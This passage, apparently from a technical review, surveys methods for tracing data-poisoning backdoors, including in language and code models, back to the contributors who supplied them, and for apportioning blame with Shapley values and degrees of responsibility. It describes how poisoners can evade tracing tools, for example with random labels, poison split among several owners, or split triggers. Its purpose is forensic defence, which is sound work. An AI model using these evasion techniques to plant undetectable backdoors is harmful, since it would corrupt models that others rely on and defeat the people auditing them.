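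| LESS, a gradient-similarity method | 23.7% | 80.3% |
| GradSim, a one-step gradient method | 22.3% | 79.5% |
| At random | 10.5% | 80.9% |
| All the examples with a trigger and a correct answer | 0% | 81.1% |

Removing about a quarter of the poison did not weaken the backdoor, while almost all of the backdoor was gone after three quarters of the poison was removed. One party supplied all the poison, but the result suggests what would happen with several. If five contributors had each supplied 100 harmful examples, removing any one contributor's examples would have left 400. That is more than the 380 or so left after the LESS removal, when the rate was still 80%, so all five would probably have passed the remove-one test. Removing four contributors' examples at once would have left 100, fewer than the 127 or so left in the third row, and the backdoor would probably have disappeared.

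The last row supports the earlier inference about hospital B, whose photographs had one dot and a correct label. Removing every example of that kind did not weaken the response to the complete trigger. One would expect the trigger to then begin working in the wrong context, but Li's team did not report whether it did.

The results behind some of the averages vary widely. In another test, LESS picked a set with only 11.3% of the harmful examples, about what a random choice would contain, but the attack success rate still fell to 62.0%, with a spread of 29 points. The model may simply have failed to learn the backdoor in at least one of the three runs, so an investigator who retrained only once could have been misled.

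### Finding planted examples and finding examples that matter

The table combines two tests that researchers often run separately. In a retrieval test, they plant known poison and check whether a method finds it. In a removal test, they delete the examples a method picks, retrain, and check whether the behaviour changes. Tailor and colleagues ran both and got quite different results for some methods.

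For the removal test, they trained ResNet-9 on clean CIFAR-10 images and took 100 test images that it classified correctly. For each image, they removed the training examples that a method ranked highest, choosing only from the image's own class, and counted how often the retrained model got the image wrong. They repeated this with clothing images and a set of short texts. Their own methods did well on the images, though TRAK, an existing method that compares compressed gradients, was almost as good on CIFAR-10. On the texts, KronInfluence, an influence function that uses a substitute for the Hessian that takes less computation, was the strongest method when they removed few examples.

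The retrieval test again used ResNet-9 and CIFAR-10, but added a backdoor with a different small pattern for each of the ten classes and 50 poisoned images per class. The attack worked almost every time. For each triggered test image, they counted how many of the 50 relevant poisoned images were among a method's top 50. KronInfluence found about three, and TRAK found fewer than one, which is no better than chance. A plain comparison of the network's internal representations found 49, and one of the new methods, InfoLoss, found all 50. InfoLoss measures how much more uncertain the model would be about a prediction if a set of examples were missing.

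On CIFAR-10, a method that came close to the best at choosing clean images to remove was useless at finding poisoned ones. The comparison is imperfect because the researchers did not remove poisoned images and retrain, so the two tests measured different behaviour on different data.

The influence formula offers a possible explanation, which Tailor's group did not test. In the two-class model, the shift $u_j$ from an example is proportional to the gap between its label and the model's prediction. If fifty poisoned images together train a backdoor thoroughly, the model's predictions on them almost exactly match the labels the attacker chose, so the gap and each image's score are nearly zero.

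KronInfluence often placed one poisoned image at or near the top of its list. That might be enough to identify the source if one party had supplied all 50 poisoned images, but if several contributors had supplied them, the list might lead to one contributor and miss the others.

Experiments on language models gave similar results. In *Where Did It Go Wrong?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) planted a small set of backdoor examples in fine-tuning data for Llama2-7B. The trigger worked 99.2% of the time after training on the mixture and never after training on the clean data alone, so the poisoned examples as a group caused the backdoor. On the same kind of scale as before, a classical influence function scored 0.060 at finding these examples, while their own method, which compares the model's internal state and the correction that state would need, scored 1.000. Across three models, no existing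 method they tried scored above 0.113.

High retrieval scores may partly reflect easy tests. InfoLoss ignores the training labels when it computes its uncertainty, and so does comparing representations. Ignoring labels doesn't matter when every image with the pattern is poisoned, as in the CIFAR-10 test, but the science questions also included harmless examples with a trigger. Comparing representations placed 21% of these harmless examples in its top 500, twice as many as a random choice would. In the hospitals' case, a method that looks for similar photographs would flag both the attacker and the clinic whose doctors mark lesions with a blue pen.

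A successful retrieval test is evidence that a method can find which contributors hold examples like the planted ones. It doesn't show that the backdoor would have been weaker without those contributors. A removal test doesn't show that anyone altered data. If the poison is redundant, removing any one contributor may not weaken the backdoor at all, even when every poisoned example has been correctly identified.

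### From scores for examples to scores for contributors

Most of these methods score individual examples, so an investigator must combine the scores to blame a hospital, and the result can depend on how they are combined. Suppose hospital A supplied 1,000 photographs, of which 50 are poisoned and score 0.08 each, while the rest score zero. Hospital D, which is honest, supplied 6,000 photographs that each score 0.001, perhaps only because of estimation error. Hospital D then has the higher total score (6 against 4), although hospital A has the higher average (0.004 against 0.001).

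| Rule | Hospital A | Hospital D | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of scores | 4 | 6 | D |
| Average score | 0.004 | 0.001 | A |
| Number among the 50 highest scores | 50 | 0 | A |

The sum matches the derivation best because it estimates the effect of removing everything the hospital supplied. However, it favours small contributors, and tiny errors on thousands of honest photographs can outweigh real poison. Positive and negative scores can also cancel, so a poisoner whose clean photographs weaken the backdoor may have a total near zero. The average corrects for size, but A could bring its average below D's by adding 9,000 harmless photographs. A count of the highest scores is harder to dilute, but it has the same weakness as first-order lists, and a party with several accounts can divide its count among them.

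The pair term carries over to contributors without difficulty. If $u_A$ and $u_B$ are the sums of the shifts from the two hospitals' photographs, then removing both has the effect of removing each separately plus a shared amount:

$$\hat I(A \cup B) = \hat I(A) + \hat I(B) + \frac{1}{n^2}\, u_A^\top H_f\, u_B$$

The shared amount belongs to neither hospital alone, and the formula doesn't specify how to divide it, so an investigator who wants one number for each hospital has to choose a rule.

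Computing these scores requires gradients for data that the hospitals are not allowed to share. Each hospital could compute its own total gradient and send that instead of its photographs. But the formula also needs the Hessian, which averages over all the hospitals' photographs, so every hospital would have to help compute that too. A dishonest hospital could send a false total gradient, or leave the poisoned photographs out of it. The fingerprints and hashes that systems like CalTrain record during training would make such omissions easier to detect.

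## Tracing tools tested against several poisoners

A tracing tool starts from one bad output and returns a list of suspected contributors. In the hospitals' case, the dermatologist would give the tool one photograph with the blue dot, and it would list the hospitals suspected of causing the error. Some tools remove the suspects' data and check whether the error disappears, while others compare the error with each contributor's data.

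### Removing suspects until the error goes away

Shan and three colleagues proposed Poison Forensics in 2022. As Rose and colleagues describe it, the tool starts by treating every training example as possible poison and groups the examples by their gradients, so that those pushing the model in similar directions fall into one cluster. It then makes the model "unlearn" one cluster at a time with a few updates, which take less compute than full retraining. If the model still makes the reported error after unlearning a cluster, the tool rules that cluster out. It repeats this until it can rule out no more examples, and treats the rest as the poison.

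Camel, the system from *Cryptographic Auditing for Collaborative Learning*, applies the same idea to contributors. It unlearns each data owner's whole dataset in turn and checks whether the error goes away. This is the remove-one test, but with unlearning in place of retraining because it takes less computation.

When several owners hold the same poison, Poison Forensics can unlearn all the copies together if they fall into one cluster, whoever supplied them. Camel unlearns one owner's copy and leaves the others in place.

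### Why a second copy defeats retraining

Rose and colleagues proved that leaving out one owner can fail completely when even two owners hold the same poison. Let $L_c(\theta)$ be the average loss of a model with parameters $\theta$ on clean data and $L_p(\theta)$ its average loss on poisoned data. If a share $\alpha$ of the training data is clean, training minimises

$$L(\theta) = \alpha L_c(\theta) + (1-\alpha) L_p(\theta)$$

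Suppose some model reaches the lowest possible loss on both clean and poisoned data. This is plausible for a backdoor because clean photographs don't contain the trigger, so a large enough network can learn the right labels for photographs without a dot and the label "harmless" for photographs with one.

That model then also has the lowest possible mixed loss, and any model that does worse on either kind of data has a higher one. This is true for every $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, however small the poisoned share is.

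Suppose ten owners supply equal amounts of data, and two of them hold identical poisoned datasets. Retraining without one of the two raises the clean share from 80% to 89%, but the best models are the same as before and still have the backdoor. Testing each owner this way therefore clears both poisoners. This "any one is enough" pattern follows here from the training objective.

The proof is idealised because it assumes that training finds a perfect minimum and that one copy of the poison works as well as two. With a real backdoor, removing one of two owners could leave too little poison for it to work. Rose's group illustrated the proof with a diagram but did not retrain any models to test it. Still, the retraining experiment by Li's group in the previous section is consistent with the proof's conclusion.

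### Why cheap unlearning can do better

Camel's unlearning doesn't reproduce retraining, which is partly an advantage when there are several culprits. It trains the model to give every class the same probability on the removed owner's data. If a removed culprit's photographs have the blue dot, the model learns to be unsure about photographs with the dot in general, which works against the other culprits' poison.

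Rose and colleagues worked out the size of this effect for a model that has learned its data perfectly. Let $q$ be the probability that the model gives the attacker's answer on a triggered image, $r$ the share of the poison that the tool unlearns, and $C$ the number of classes. After unlearning, the probability is

$$q + r\left(\frac{1}{C} - q\right)$$

Unlearning an honest owner's data leaves the probability at $q$. The table gives the formula's values for ten classes when the tool unlearns the data of one of several equal culprits.

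| Number of culprits | Starting from 100% | Starting from 12% |
|---|---|---|
| One | 10% | 10% |
| Two | 55% | 11% |
| Four | 77.5% | 11.5% |

A drop from 100% to 77.5% is easy to see, so the tool can still detect one poisoner among four. In the last column, the drop is barely visible. A model that gives the attacker's answer a probability of 12% can still choose it, since the other nine classes have less than 10% each. An attack that leaves the model only slightly favoring the attacker's answer can therefore keep its backdoor and evade this kind of tool. Rose's group built such an attack by giving many of the triggered examples random labels, and the results are below.

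### Comparing directions instead

Gradient comparison builds on TracIn, the method from the previous section that sums gradient similarities over saved versions of a model, and does not estimate what would happen without a given owner. Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022), in *Identifying a Training-Set Attack's Target Using Renormalized Influence Estimation*, found that TracIn and several similar methods overlook training examples that the model already predicts confidently, because those examples have small gradients. The same weakness may explain why influence functions missed thoroughly learned poison in the previous section.

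In one test, 150 handwritten zeros labeled as airplanes were added to 10,000 photographs of frogs and airplanes. When used to find the training examples that had influenced the model's answer on a new zero, existing tracing methods consistently failed to rank the 150 zeros near the top.

Their remedy was to compare only the directions of the gradients and ignore their lengths. The score of a training example $z$ for an error $\hat z$ is

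$$I(z, \hat z) = \sum_{t} \eta_t \, \frac{\nabla \ell(\theta_t; z) \cdot \nabla \ell(\theta_t; \hat z)}{\lVert \nabla \ell(\theta_t; z) \rVert \, \lVert \nabla \ell(\theta_t; \hat z) \rVert}$$

where $\theta_t$ are the saved models and $\eta_t$ is the learning rate at each one. The fraction is 1 when the example and the error push the model in the same direction and −1 when they push in opposite directions. Adjusting the existing methods in this way improved their ranking of the zeros by a factor of up to 25.

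UTrace combines these scores into one responsibility score for each data owner. During training, the servers save some versions of the model and a compressed gradient for each example, taken from the last one or two layers. When someone reports an error, the servers compute its gradient at each saved version and score every training example against it. An owner's responsibility score is the average score of its highest-scoring examples, and the tests on CIFAR-10 used the top 32.

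For a given set of saved models, an example's score depends only on the example and the error. If two owners hold the same poisoned photograph, both copies get the same score, and neither lowers the other's. UTrace can therefore rank all four hospitals highly even when removing any one of them would change nothing. For the same reason, a high score doesn't show that an owner was decisive, and the scores don't show how many of the highly ranked owners would have been enough to cause the error.

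UTrace's accuracy depends heavily on how many examples it averages. If it averages too few, it can miss the poison, and if it averages too many, honest examples dilute the score. In one test with four culprits, it identified nearly all of them when it averaged 32 examples and fewer than 40% when it averaged 64. For another kind of poisoning, 256 worked best, and an investigator won't know the right number in advance. Even at 32, an owner with only 20 poisoned examples would have its score diluted by at least 12 honest ones.

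### Error rates with one to four culprits

Rose and colleagues compared UTrace with approximate unlearning in tests with ten data owners, one to four of them malicious. They divided a fixed amount of poison at random among the malicious owners. To set the accusation threshold, they trained models without poison and chose a level at which the tool would accuse 0.1% of honest owners.

The table gives the share of malicious owners that each tool flagged on CIFAR-10. "Marked images" refers to the standard backdoor attack, which uses a visible trigger and a wrong label. The "group attack" mislabels images that resemble a chosen group of test images. Witches' Brew and Sleeper Agent alter training images slightly and leave their labels correct.

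| Attack | Tool | One culprit | Two | Three | Four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marked images | UTrace | 99.8% | 99.4% | 99.0% | 95.5% |
| | Unlearning | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Marked images, many random labels | UTrace | 99.5% | 99.2% | 98.8% | 95.3% |
| | Unlearning | 22.1% | 5.6% | 1.6% | 0% |
| Group attack | UTrace | 72.2% | 63.5% | 47.1% | 24.0% |
| | Unlearning | 92.1% | 54.8% | 19.8% | 1.6% |
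| Sleeper Agent | UTrace | 35.3% | 26.1% | 16.0% | 0.2% |
| | Unlearning | 79.4% | 47.2% | 23.1% | 9.4% |
| Witches' Brew | UTrace | 50.0% | 18.8% | 1.4% | 0% |
| | Unlearning | 25.0% | 8.3% | 1.4% | 0% |

UTrace flagged at most 0.1% of honest owners in these tests. Unlearning did about as well except on the standard marked images, where it flagged 2.5% of honest owners when there was one poisoner and 0.2% when there were four.

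Unlearning found every culprit behind the standard backdoor, even when four owners each supplied part of the poison. As the formula above predicts, the theorem about retraining doesn't apply to this substitute, which takes less compute. But unlearning failed on the random labels even with one culprit, so the number of culprits was not its only weakness.

For most of the attacks, detection became much worse as the number of culprits grew. With a fixed amount of poison, adding culprits reduces both the amount each one holds and the number of honest owners to compare them with, so the tests don't separate these two causes.

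In a further test with 20 owners, eight of them malicious, UTrace identified 43.2% of the malicious owners behind the standard backdoor, compared with 95.5% when four of ten owners were malicious. For the group attack, the rate rose from 24.0% with ten owners to 60.2% with 20. Both tests had the same proportion of malicious owners, so the proportion alone doesn't determine how well the tool works.

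The tools were often much better at ranking owners than at flagging culprits. Rose's group measured ranking with mean average precision, which is 1 when every culprit ranks above every honest owner. When four culprits used the Witches' Brew attack, UTrace's value was 0.91 and it always ranked a culprit first, but no culprit's score passed the threshold for flagging. On a set of film reviews, unlearning ranked the owners perfectly in every test with up to four culprits, but in several of those tests it flagged nobody.

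Results on malware data depended heavily on the kind of backdoor. With four poisoners, UTrace flagged 98.4% of those who used a trigger designed around features that the model already relied on, but 1.6% of those who used randomly chosen features.

### When honest data points the same way

UTrace assumes that only poisoned data pushes a model strongly towards the reported error. Its tests hardly challenged this assumption because the ten data owners had almost the same mix of classes. The hospitals' mixes would differ more, since a general clinic might hold mostly examples of harmless lesions and a cancer centre mostly suspicious ones.

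In a standard classifier, the final-layer gradient is the prediction error (the predicted probabilities minus the label) multiplied by the network's internal representation of the image. The similarity of two gradients is therefore the similarity of their prediction errors times the similarity of their representations. With two classes, the similarity of the errors is always 1 if the labels agree and −1 if they differ.

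In the lesion model, a tool that used only the final layer would find that every photograph labelled "harmless" pushes the model towards the error, including the correctly labelled ones. The poisoned photographs would stand out only if the network represented them as more similar to the reported photograph than the correctly labelled ones, which it probably would if it responds strongly to the dot.

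Jia, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning*, tested unequal data directly. Their tool, FLForensics, works in federated learning, where the server can save the shared model and each contributor's update at intervals. It first gives each contributor a score

$$s_i = -\sum_t \eta_t \, \nabla \ell(x, y; w_t) \cdot g_t^{i}$$

where $x$ is the misread input, $y$ the wrong answer, $w_t$ the shared model in round $t$ and $g_t^{i}$ contributor $i$'s update. The score is large when the contributor's updates repeatedly made the wrong answer more likely.

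Malicious contributors had large scores, but so did honest contributors with many examples of the attacker's target class, because their updates made that class more likely for almost any input. When Jia and colleagues relied on this score alone, they wrongly accused between 10% and 16% of honest contributors in 13 of 15 tests. The assumption that honest data never aligns strongly with the error is therefore false when contributors hold different mixtures of classes.

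FLForensics corrects for this with a second score, $s'_i$, computed in the same way from a random input with the same label. An honest contributor with many examples of that class scores highly on both inputs, whereas a malicious contributor scores highly mainly on the misread input. The tool groups contributors by their two scores and treats the groups with a positive average $s_i$ as suspects. It then labels the suspect groups with the lowest ratios of $s'_i$ to $s_i$ as malicious.

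Jia and colleagues tested FLForensics against three attacks on each of five datasets, with 20% of the contributors malicious. It made no mistakes in 11 of the 15 tests. In the other four, it flagged at most 3.8% of the honest contributors and missed at most 12.5% of the malicious ones. They also varied the number of malicious contributors among 100, using one of the attacks on CIFAR-10.

| Malicious contributors | Malicious contributors missed | Honest contributors accused |
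|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 20 | 0 | 0 |
| 30 | 1 | 0 |
| 40 | 2 | 0 |

These results are better than UTrace's for large numbers of culprits, but the settings differ too much for a direct comparison. Each malicious contributor in the federated tests trained on its own poisoned examples, whereas the culprits in UTrace's tests split a fixed amount of poisoned data.

Jia's group also adapted Poison Forensics to the same 15 tests, giving it access to the contributors' data. It found every malicious contributor in 13 of them, although 20% of contributors shared the poison. This fits its design, since it can remove similar poison from many sources together. But it also wrongly flagged up to 37.5% of the honest contributors.

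FLForensics can flag honest contributors as malicious when something other than poisoning caused the reported error. Its cutoff is the ratio for all the suspicious groups combined, which is a weighted average of the groups' own ratios. At least one group must be at or below that average, so the tool flags somebody whenever any suspicious group exists. In one test where the trigger was too small to work, with an attack success rate of 0.1%, FLForensics missed all 20 malicious contributors and flagged 10 honest ones.

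Jia and colleagues offer a separate check for whether a reported error comes from a backdoor. It correctly classified 96% of triggered inputs and 98% of ordinary errors. The hospitals would need to run this check first, but an innocent contributor could still be blamed, because the second score corrects for having many examples of one class but not for having honest examples that resemble the trigger. If the clinic whose doctors use a blue pen had many harmless lesions, its updates might raise the probability of "harmless" mainly for photographs with blue marks, as an attacker's would.

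In one case, Jia and colleagues retrained the model without the contributors that the tool had flagged, who included 18 of the 20 poisoners. The attack success rate fell from 17.4% to 5.6%. This is evidence that the flagged group caused much of the backdoor, but it doesn't show that any one of the 18 was needed for it.

### Documents, code files and several attackers

Many AI systems look up documents in a database when they answer a question, and an attacker can plant false documents there. RAGOrigin traces these documents rather than training data. It scores each retrieved document by how readily the system retrieves it and how it affects the answer, then separates the high-scoring documents from the rest. An investigator can delete two suspect documents at once and ask the question again in seconds, whereas the same experiment on training data requires retraining the model.

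Gao, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Beware What You Autocomplete*, tested RAGOrigin on training data as a comparison for their own tool, CodeTracer. They fine-tuned code-completion models on 80,000 clean files and, for most attacks, 20 poisoned ones. RAGOrigin missed between 46% and 94% of the poisoned files. Poison Forensics missed between 17% and 89%, which Gao's team attributed to poisoned code looking too much like ordinary code to form a separate cluster.

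CodeTracer uses a language model instead of gradients or unlearning. The model summarises the unsafe behaviour in the reported code, a search finds the 500 training files most similar to it, and the model judges whether each one contains the same behaviour. CodeTracer missed at most 3% of the poisoned files but also flagged between 25 and 72 clean ones, which is a tiny share of the 80,000 files but more than the 20 that the attacker had planted. If every file had a different author, most of the flagged authors would be innocent.

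Gao and colleagues also tested several attacks at once. In one test, different poisoning methods contributed to the same bad completion, and they report that CodeTracer still traced the responsible files accurately. In another, four backdoors were present but only one had caused the error, and the tool correctly identified it. The "several attackers" in these tests were different kinds of poison, which one person could have planted, so the tests are more about identifying suspect files than working out how many people were responsible.

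### A trigger in pieces

No reported test of these tools uses a split trigger. In UTrace's experiments, the malicious owners divided one pool of poisoned examples, so each held complete examples of the same attack. One of the text backdoors in those experiments used four different pairs of characters, but each poisoned sentence contained a complete pair that could work as a trigger by itself. In FLForensics's tests, the malicious contributors all used the same attack.

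In the closest test, from CodeTracer, the unsafe behaviour appeared only when several planted pieces of code were combined. One function created a web-page template, another displayed it and a third joined the two. Gao's team reports that the tool traced the whole chain to the responsible files. This shows that a tool can find parts that look harmless separately, at least when their meaning is visible in the code. A fragment of a blue dot has no such meaning. The test also traced the behaviour only to files, not to contributors.

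Gradient comparison would probably find many of the contributors to a split image trigger. Their examples all have the attacker's label, and in the matched experiments described earlier, a single piece often had most of the complete trigger's effect. The model would therefore represent a photograph with one piece somewhat like a photograph with all of them. A contributor whose piece had little effect alone would rank lower, despite having done the same thing as the others.

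There is less reason to expect tracing to work on backdoors that need every part. The mathematical guarantee for FLForensics assumes that each malicious contributor's update, taken alone, makes the wrong answer at least as likely as any honest update does. A contribution that helps only in combination can violate this assumption. For example, Hospital B's correctly labelled one-dot photographs made the two-dot backdoor harder to discover. With two classes and only the final layer considered, the tool would treat those photographs as making the wrong answer less likely, and would rank B among the least suspicious hospitals.

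Rose and colleagues also noted that poisoned examples might change how a network represents images without pushing it directly towards the attacker's answer, which would leave UTrace with nothing to detect. They didn't build such an attack, so it's unclear whether it would work. For an ordinary split trigger, the investigator could at least run the tool several times, first with a photograph of the complete dot and then with photographs that show only part of it. A hospital that ranked low on the whole dot might rank high on its own fragment.

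## Formulas that divide blame

The four hospitals' remove-one effects can add up to four times the backdoor's strength or to zero, but cooperative game theory has formulas that divide all of a joint result among the people who produced it. The best known is the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953.

### Averaging over orders of arrival

If the hospitals join the training one at a time and the model is retrained after each arrival, each hospital can be assigned the rise in the backdoor's strength that follows its arrival. A hospital's Shapley value is the average of this rise over all possible orders of arrival.

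A hospital's Shapley value is its average contribution over the 24 orders in which four hospitals can arrive. If the backdoor needs all four, hospital A raises the backdoor's strength from 0 to 1 only when it arrives last, which happens in 6 of the 24 orders, so its Shapley value is 1/4. The value is also 1/4 if any one hospital is enough, because A then has to arrive first, and if any two are enough, because A has to arrive second. When the effects simply add, A contributes 0.25 in every order. All four patterns from the earlier tables therefore give every hospital a share of 1/4.

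The general formula for contributor $i$ among $n$ contributors is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

The fraction is the probability that exactly the members of $S$ arrive before $i$. The public collection is included from the start, so $v(\varnothing)$ is the backdoor's strength with that collection alone.

The Shapley value is the only rule that meets these four conditions, or axioms:

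- The shares add up to the whole effect, $v(N) - v(\varnothing)$. Economists call this efficiency.
- Two contributors who would add the same amount to every group get equal shares (symmetry).
- A contributor who would add nothing to any group gets nothing.
- If the result is a sum of separate results, a contributor's share is the sum of its shares in each (additivity).

Because an attack success rate is an average over test photographs, the last condition makes a hospital's share of the rate equal to the average of its shares for the individual photographs.

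None of the conditions concerns honesty. In the experiment where a model learned to answer in German, it needed both poisoned and clean examples to do so. If a poisoner supplied one kind and an honest contributor the other, each would get half the blame. Treating the clean data as part of the background would avoid this, but, as with the add-one test, only if the investigator already knows who is honest.

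### A second number for pairs

The shares are the same whether the hospitals' contributions are jointly needed or redundant, so an investigator needs another number to tell these cases apart. The Shapley interaction index, which Grabisch and Roubens derived from axioms in 1999, gives one for each pair of hospitals. *An interaction index for multichoice games* (2018) describes the axiom that makes the index easiest to understand, which is that the interaction between A and B equals A's share when B is certain to take part minus A's share when B stays out.

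Suppose the backdoor needs all four hospitals. If B takes part, the backdoor still needs A, C and D, so A's share is 1/3. If B does not, there is no backdoor and A's share is 0. The interaction between A and B is therefore 1/3 − 0 = +1/3. Suppose instead that any one hospital is enough. A adds nothing if B takes part, and has a 1/3 share if B does not, because A, C and D then split the effect equally. The interaction is 0 − 1/3 = −1/3.

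Written out, the index is

$$I_{ij} = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i,j\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-2)!}{(n-1)!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i,j\}) - v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S \cup \{j\}) + v(S)\bigr]$$

The bracket is positive when the two contributors add more together than separately, and negative when they overlap. According to *A Coopetition Index for Coalitions in Simple Games* (2024), the index should be close to the pair's share as a group when the two are effective only together, and close to the negative of that share when each can act alone. Both expectations hold here, because the pair would have a share of 1/3 if it acted as one contributor alongside the other two hospitals.

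However, the index can miss an interaction. Suppose any two hospitals are enough. If B is present, any one of the other three completes the backdoor, so A's share is 1/3. If B is absent, any two of the other three are enough, and A's share is again 1/3. The interaction is therefore 0, as it is when the effects add. The remove-one and add-one tests also gave 0 for every hospital in this case. The corresponding index for groups of three is −1/2 here and 0 when the effects add, so it separates the two cases, but an investigator would have to think of calculating it.

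The index also lacks one of the Shapley value's main advantages. *Faith-Shap* (2022) notes that the index does not satisfy the interaction version of efficiency, so the numbers for single contributors, pairs and larger groups don't add up to the total effect.

### What the formula is used for

Most work on the Shapley value in machine learning concerns payment for useful data. In *What is your data worth?*, Ghorbani and Zou (2019) proposed valuing training data by its average contribution to a model's performance. They took $v$ as a measure such as accuracy on test data, and a contributor could be one example or a whole source. According to *Rethinking Data Shapley for Data Selection Tasks* (2024), researchers increasingly regarded this method as a standard tool for judging data quality, particularly in healthcare.

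The Shapley formula is determined by four conditions together: symmetry, additivity, the rule that useless data gets nothing, and efficiency. Ghorbani and Zou claimed that the first three determine it up to a constant multiplier, but the Banzhaf index also meets those three and gives different shares once there are more than two contributors. It treats every group of other contributors as equally likely, instead of every order.

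In one test, Ghorbani and Zou looked for mislabeled examples by inspecting the lowest-valued examples first. With all three models, this found the errors in fewer inspections than ranking the examples by the remove-one test, which did about as well as random inspection on two of them. This is evidence that averaging over many groups can reveal effects that retraining without one example misses. The hospitals would have to use the attack success rate as $v$, though, because a good backdoor hardly changes ordinary accuracy.

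Another of their experiments valued 22 British health centres as sources of data for predicting disease. The Nottingham centre had a clearly negative value for colon cancer. In the data as a whole, people who were later diagnosed tended to be older than the rest, but the researchers found no significant age difference at Nottingham and suspected that this explained the negative value. Nobody there had done anything wrong, and a contributor can make a model worse merely by having unusual patients.

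They acknowledged that a value depends on the learning algorithm, the performance measure and the rest of the data, and regarded this as desirable. But *Efficient computation and analysis of distributional Shapley values* (2020) calls it a fundamental limitation that the value is defined for one fixed dataset and ignores that the data could have turned out differently. A newer version averages the value over datasets that might have been drawn. The fixed-dataset version is probably the right one for assigning blame, since the model in question already exists.

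The more serious obstacle is the number of training runs. Ghorbani and Zou estimated values by adding contributors in random orders, stopping each order early once the remaining contributors could hardly change the performance. If a backdoor needs all of 30 contributors, stopping early saves no runs because the backdoor's strength stays at zero until the last contributor is added. Estimating each contributor's 3.3% share with a standard error of one percentage point would take about 320 random orders, or more than 9,000 training runs.

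### How far each contributor was from being decisive

Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, took a different approach in 2004. They started from elections. If a candidate wins by 6 votes to 5, every one of the six supporters was decisive, whereas in an 11–0 win nobody was, although it would be odd to say that no vote caused the victory. Their definition of causation therefore asks whether a vote would have been decisive if some other votes had been different. The degree of responsibility is

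$$\frac{1}{k+1}$$

where $k$ is the smallest number of other changes that would make the contributor decisive. Someone who could never be decisive has a degree of 0. Each supporter has a degree of 1 in the 6–5 election. In the 11–0 election, five others would have to switch sides before one more switch changed the result, so the degree is 1/6.

The hospitals' case works the same way, except that hospitals leave the training instead of switching sides. If the backdoor needs all four hospitals, each is already decisive, so its degree is 1. If any one is enough, the other three would have to leave before a given hospital became decisive, so its degree is 1/4. If any two are enough, two others would have to leave, so the degree is 1/3. These degrees distinguish patterns that the Shapley value treats alike, and they don't have to add up to a fixed total.

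| Pattern | Shapley value of each hospital | Interaction of each pair | Degree of responsibility of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effects add | 1/4 | 0 | Depends on the cutoff |
| The backdoor needs all four | 1/4 | +1/3 | 1 |
| Any one is enough | 1/4 | −1/3 | 1/4 |
| Any two are enough | 1/4 | 0 | 1/3 |

The first row has no single degree because the definition applies to events that either happened or didn't, so the investigator has to choose a cutoff strength at which the backdoor counts as present. If the effects add and the cutoff is 80%, the backdoor needs all four hospitals and each has a degree of 1. If the cutoff is 60%, three hospitals are enough and each of the four has a degree of 1/2.

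In the example where a backdoor needs at least 250 poisoned documents, the two formulas again give different answers.

| Documents supplied | Shapley value | Degree of responsibility |
|---|---|---|
| Five contributors with 60 each | 1/5 each | 1 each |
| Five contributors with 70 each | 1/5 each | 1/2 each |
| One with 70, four with 60 | 2/5 for the largest, 3/20 for the others | 1 for the largest, 1/2 for the others |
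| One with 200, four with 20 | 2/5 for the largest, 3/20 for the others | 1 for the largest, 1/2 for the others |

With 70 documents each, one other contributor would have to leave before anyone became decisive, so every degree falls to 1/2.

The largest contributor supplied 23% of the poison in one of the last two rows and 71% in the other, but the shares are identical. In both cases, the groups that can plant the backdoor are those that include the largest contributor and at least three of the others. Both formulas depend only on which groups are sufficient, so here they can't reflect how much poison anyone supplied. A rule based on document counts would treat the two cases very differently, and many people would probably find it fairer for the contributor with 200 documents.

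There is some evidence that degrees of responsibility match ordinary judgement. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), a review of research on how people explain things, reports experiments by Gerstenberg and Lagnado in which people judged the responsibility of individuals in a group. A version of the Chockler–Halpern measure predicted their answers better than either a simple counterfactual model or a model based on how far each person's performance was from the target.

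The measure depends on how one describes the events. In a standard example that Chockler and Halpern discuss, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's arrives first and breaks it. If the description includes only who threw and whether the bottle broke, each has a degree of 1/2. If it also includes whose rock hit the bottle, Billy's degree is 0, and Suzy's is 1 or 1/2 depending on which hypothetical situations one allows. The same issue arises in federated training, which happens in rounds. If hospital A's updates had planted the backdoor before hospital B's redundant poison arrived, B's degree could be 1/2 or 0, depending on whether the description included the rounds.

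Chockler and Halpern distinguish responsibility from degree of blame, which they define as the responsibility an agent should have expected to have, given what it knew before acting. In their example, ten marksmen fire at a prisoner, but only one has live bullets and nobody knows which one. That marksman has a responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but each has a degree of blame of 1/10. Similarly, the clinic whose doctors mark lesions with a blue pen could have a high degree of responsibility and a degree of blame near zero, since it had no reason to expect a backdoor. The definition can also take into account what an agent ought to have known. Chockler and Halpern say it leaves out the agent's intentions and alternatives, so it is not enough for a moral judgment.

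### Whether a share measures anything

In *Apportioning Causal Responsibility* (1988), the philosopher Elliott Sober argued that when causes interact, there is no fact about how much of the effect each one produced. For example, a field's area depends on both its length and its width. One can calculate how the area would change if either changed, but it makes no sense to ask how many of its square metres are due to the length.

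If the four hospitals' effects add, hospital A contributes 0.25 whatever the others do, and retraining can confirm this. If the backdoor needs all four, A contributes 1 to the group of the other three and 0 to every smaller group, and the actual training run does not determine which number is A's share. The Shapley value averages these contributions over the orders in which the hospitals might have joined, although they actually trained together. It is equally possible to average over groups, as the Banzhaf index does, which gives each hospital 1/8 instead of 1/4. The choice of average makes no difference to how the model behaves.

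This argument applies only to the step from the 16 coalition values of $v$ to a single number for each hospital. Whether the model would have had the backdoor without hospital A is still a factual question, even if answering it takes many training runs.

*Apportioning Causal Responsibility of Two Risk Factors for an Adverse Outcome* (Luo, Deng and colleagues, 2026) proposes a quantitative framework for dividing responsibility for something that has already happened between two risk factors, each either present or absent. Dividing blame among four hospitals for a backdoor that works only some of the time would be harder.

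Another reply accepts Sober's point and treats shares as a way to divide costs fairly. Friends who split a restaurant bill equally don't claim to have measured how much of it each person caused. They need a rule that everyone can accept in advance, and the hospitals may need one too if they have to divide the cost of repairing the model. The axioms can then be debated as conditions of fairness.

### Axioms for blame

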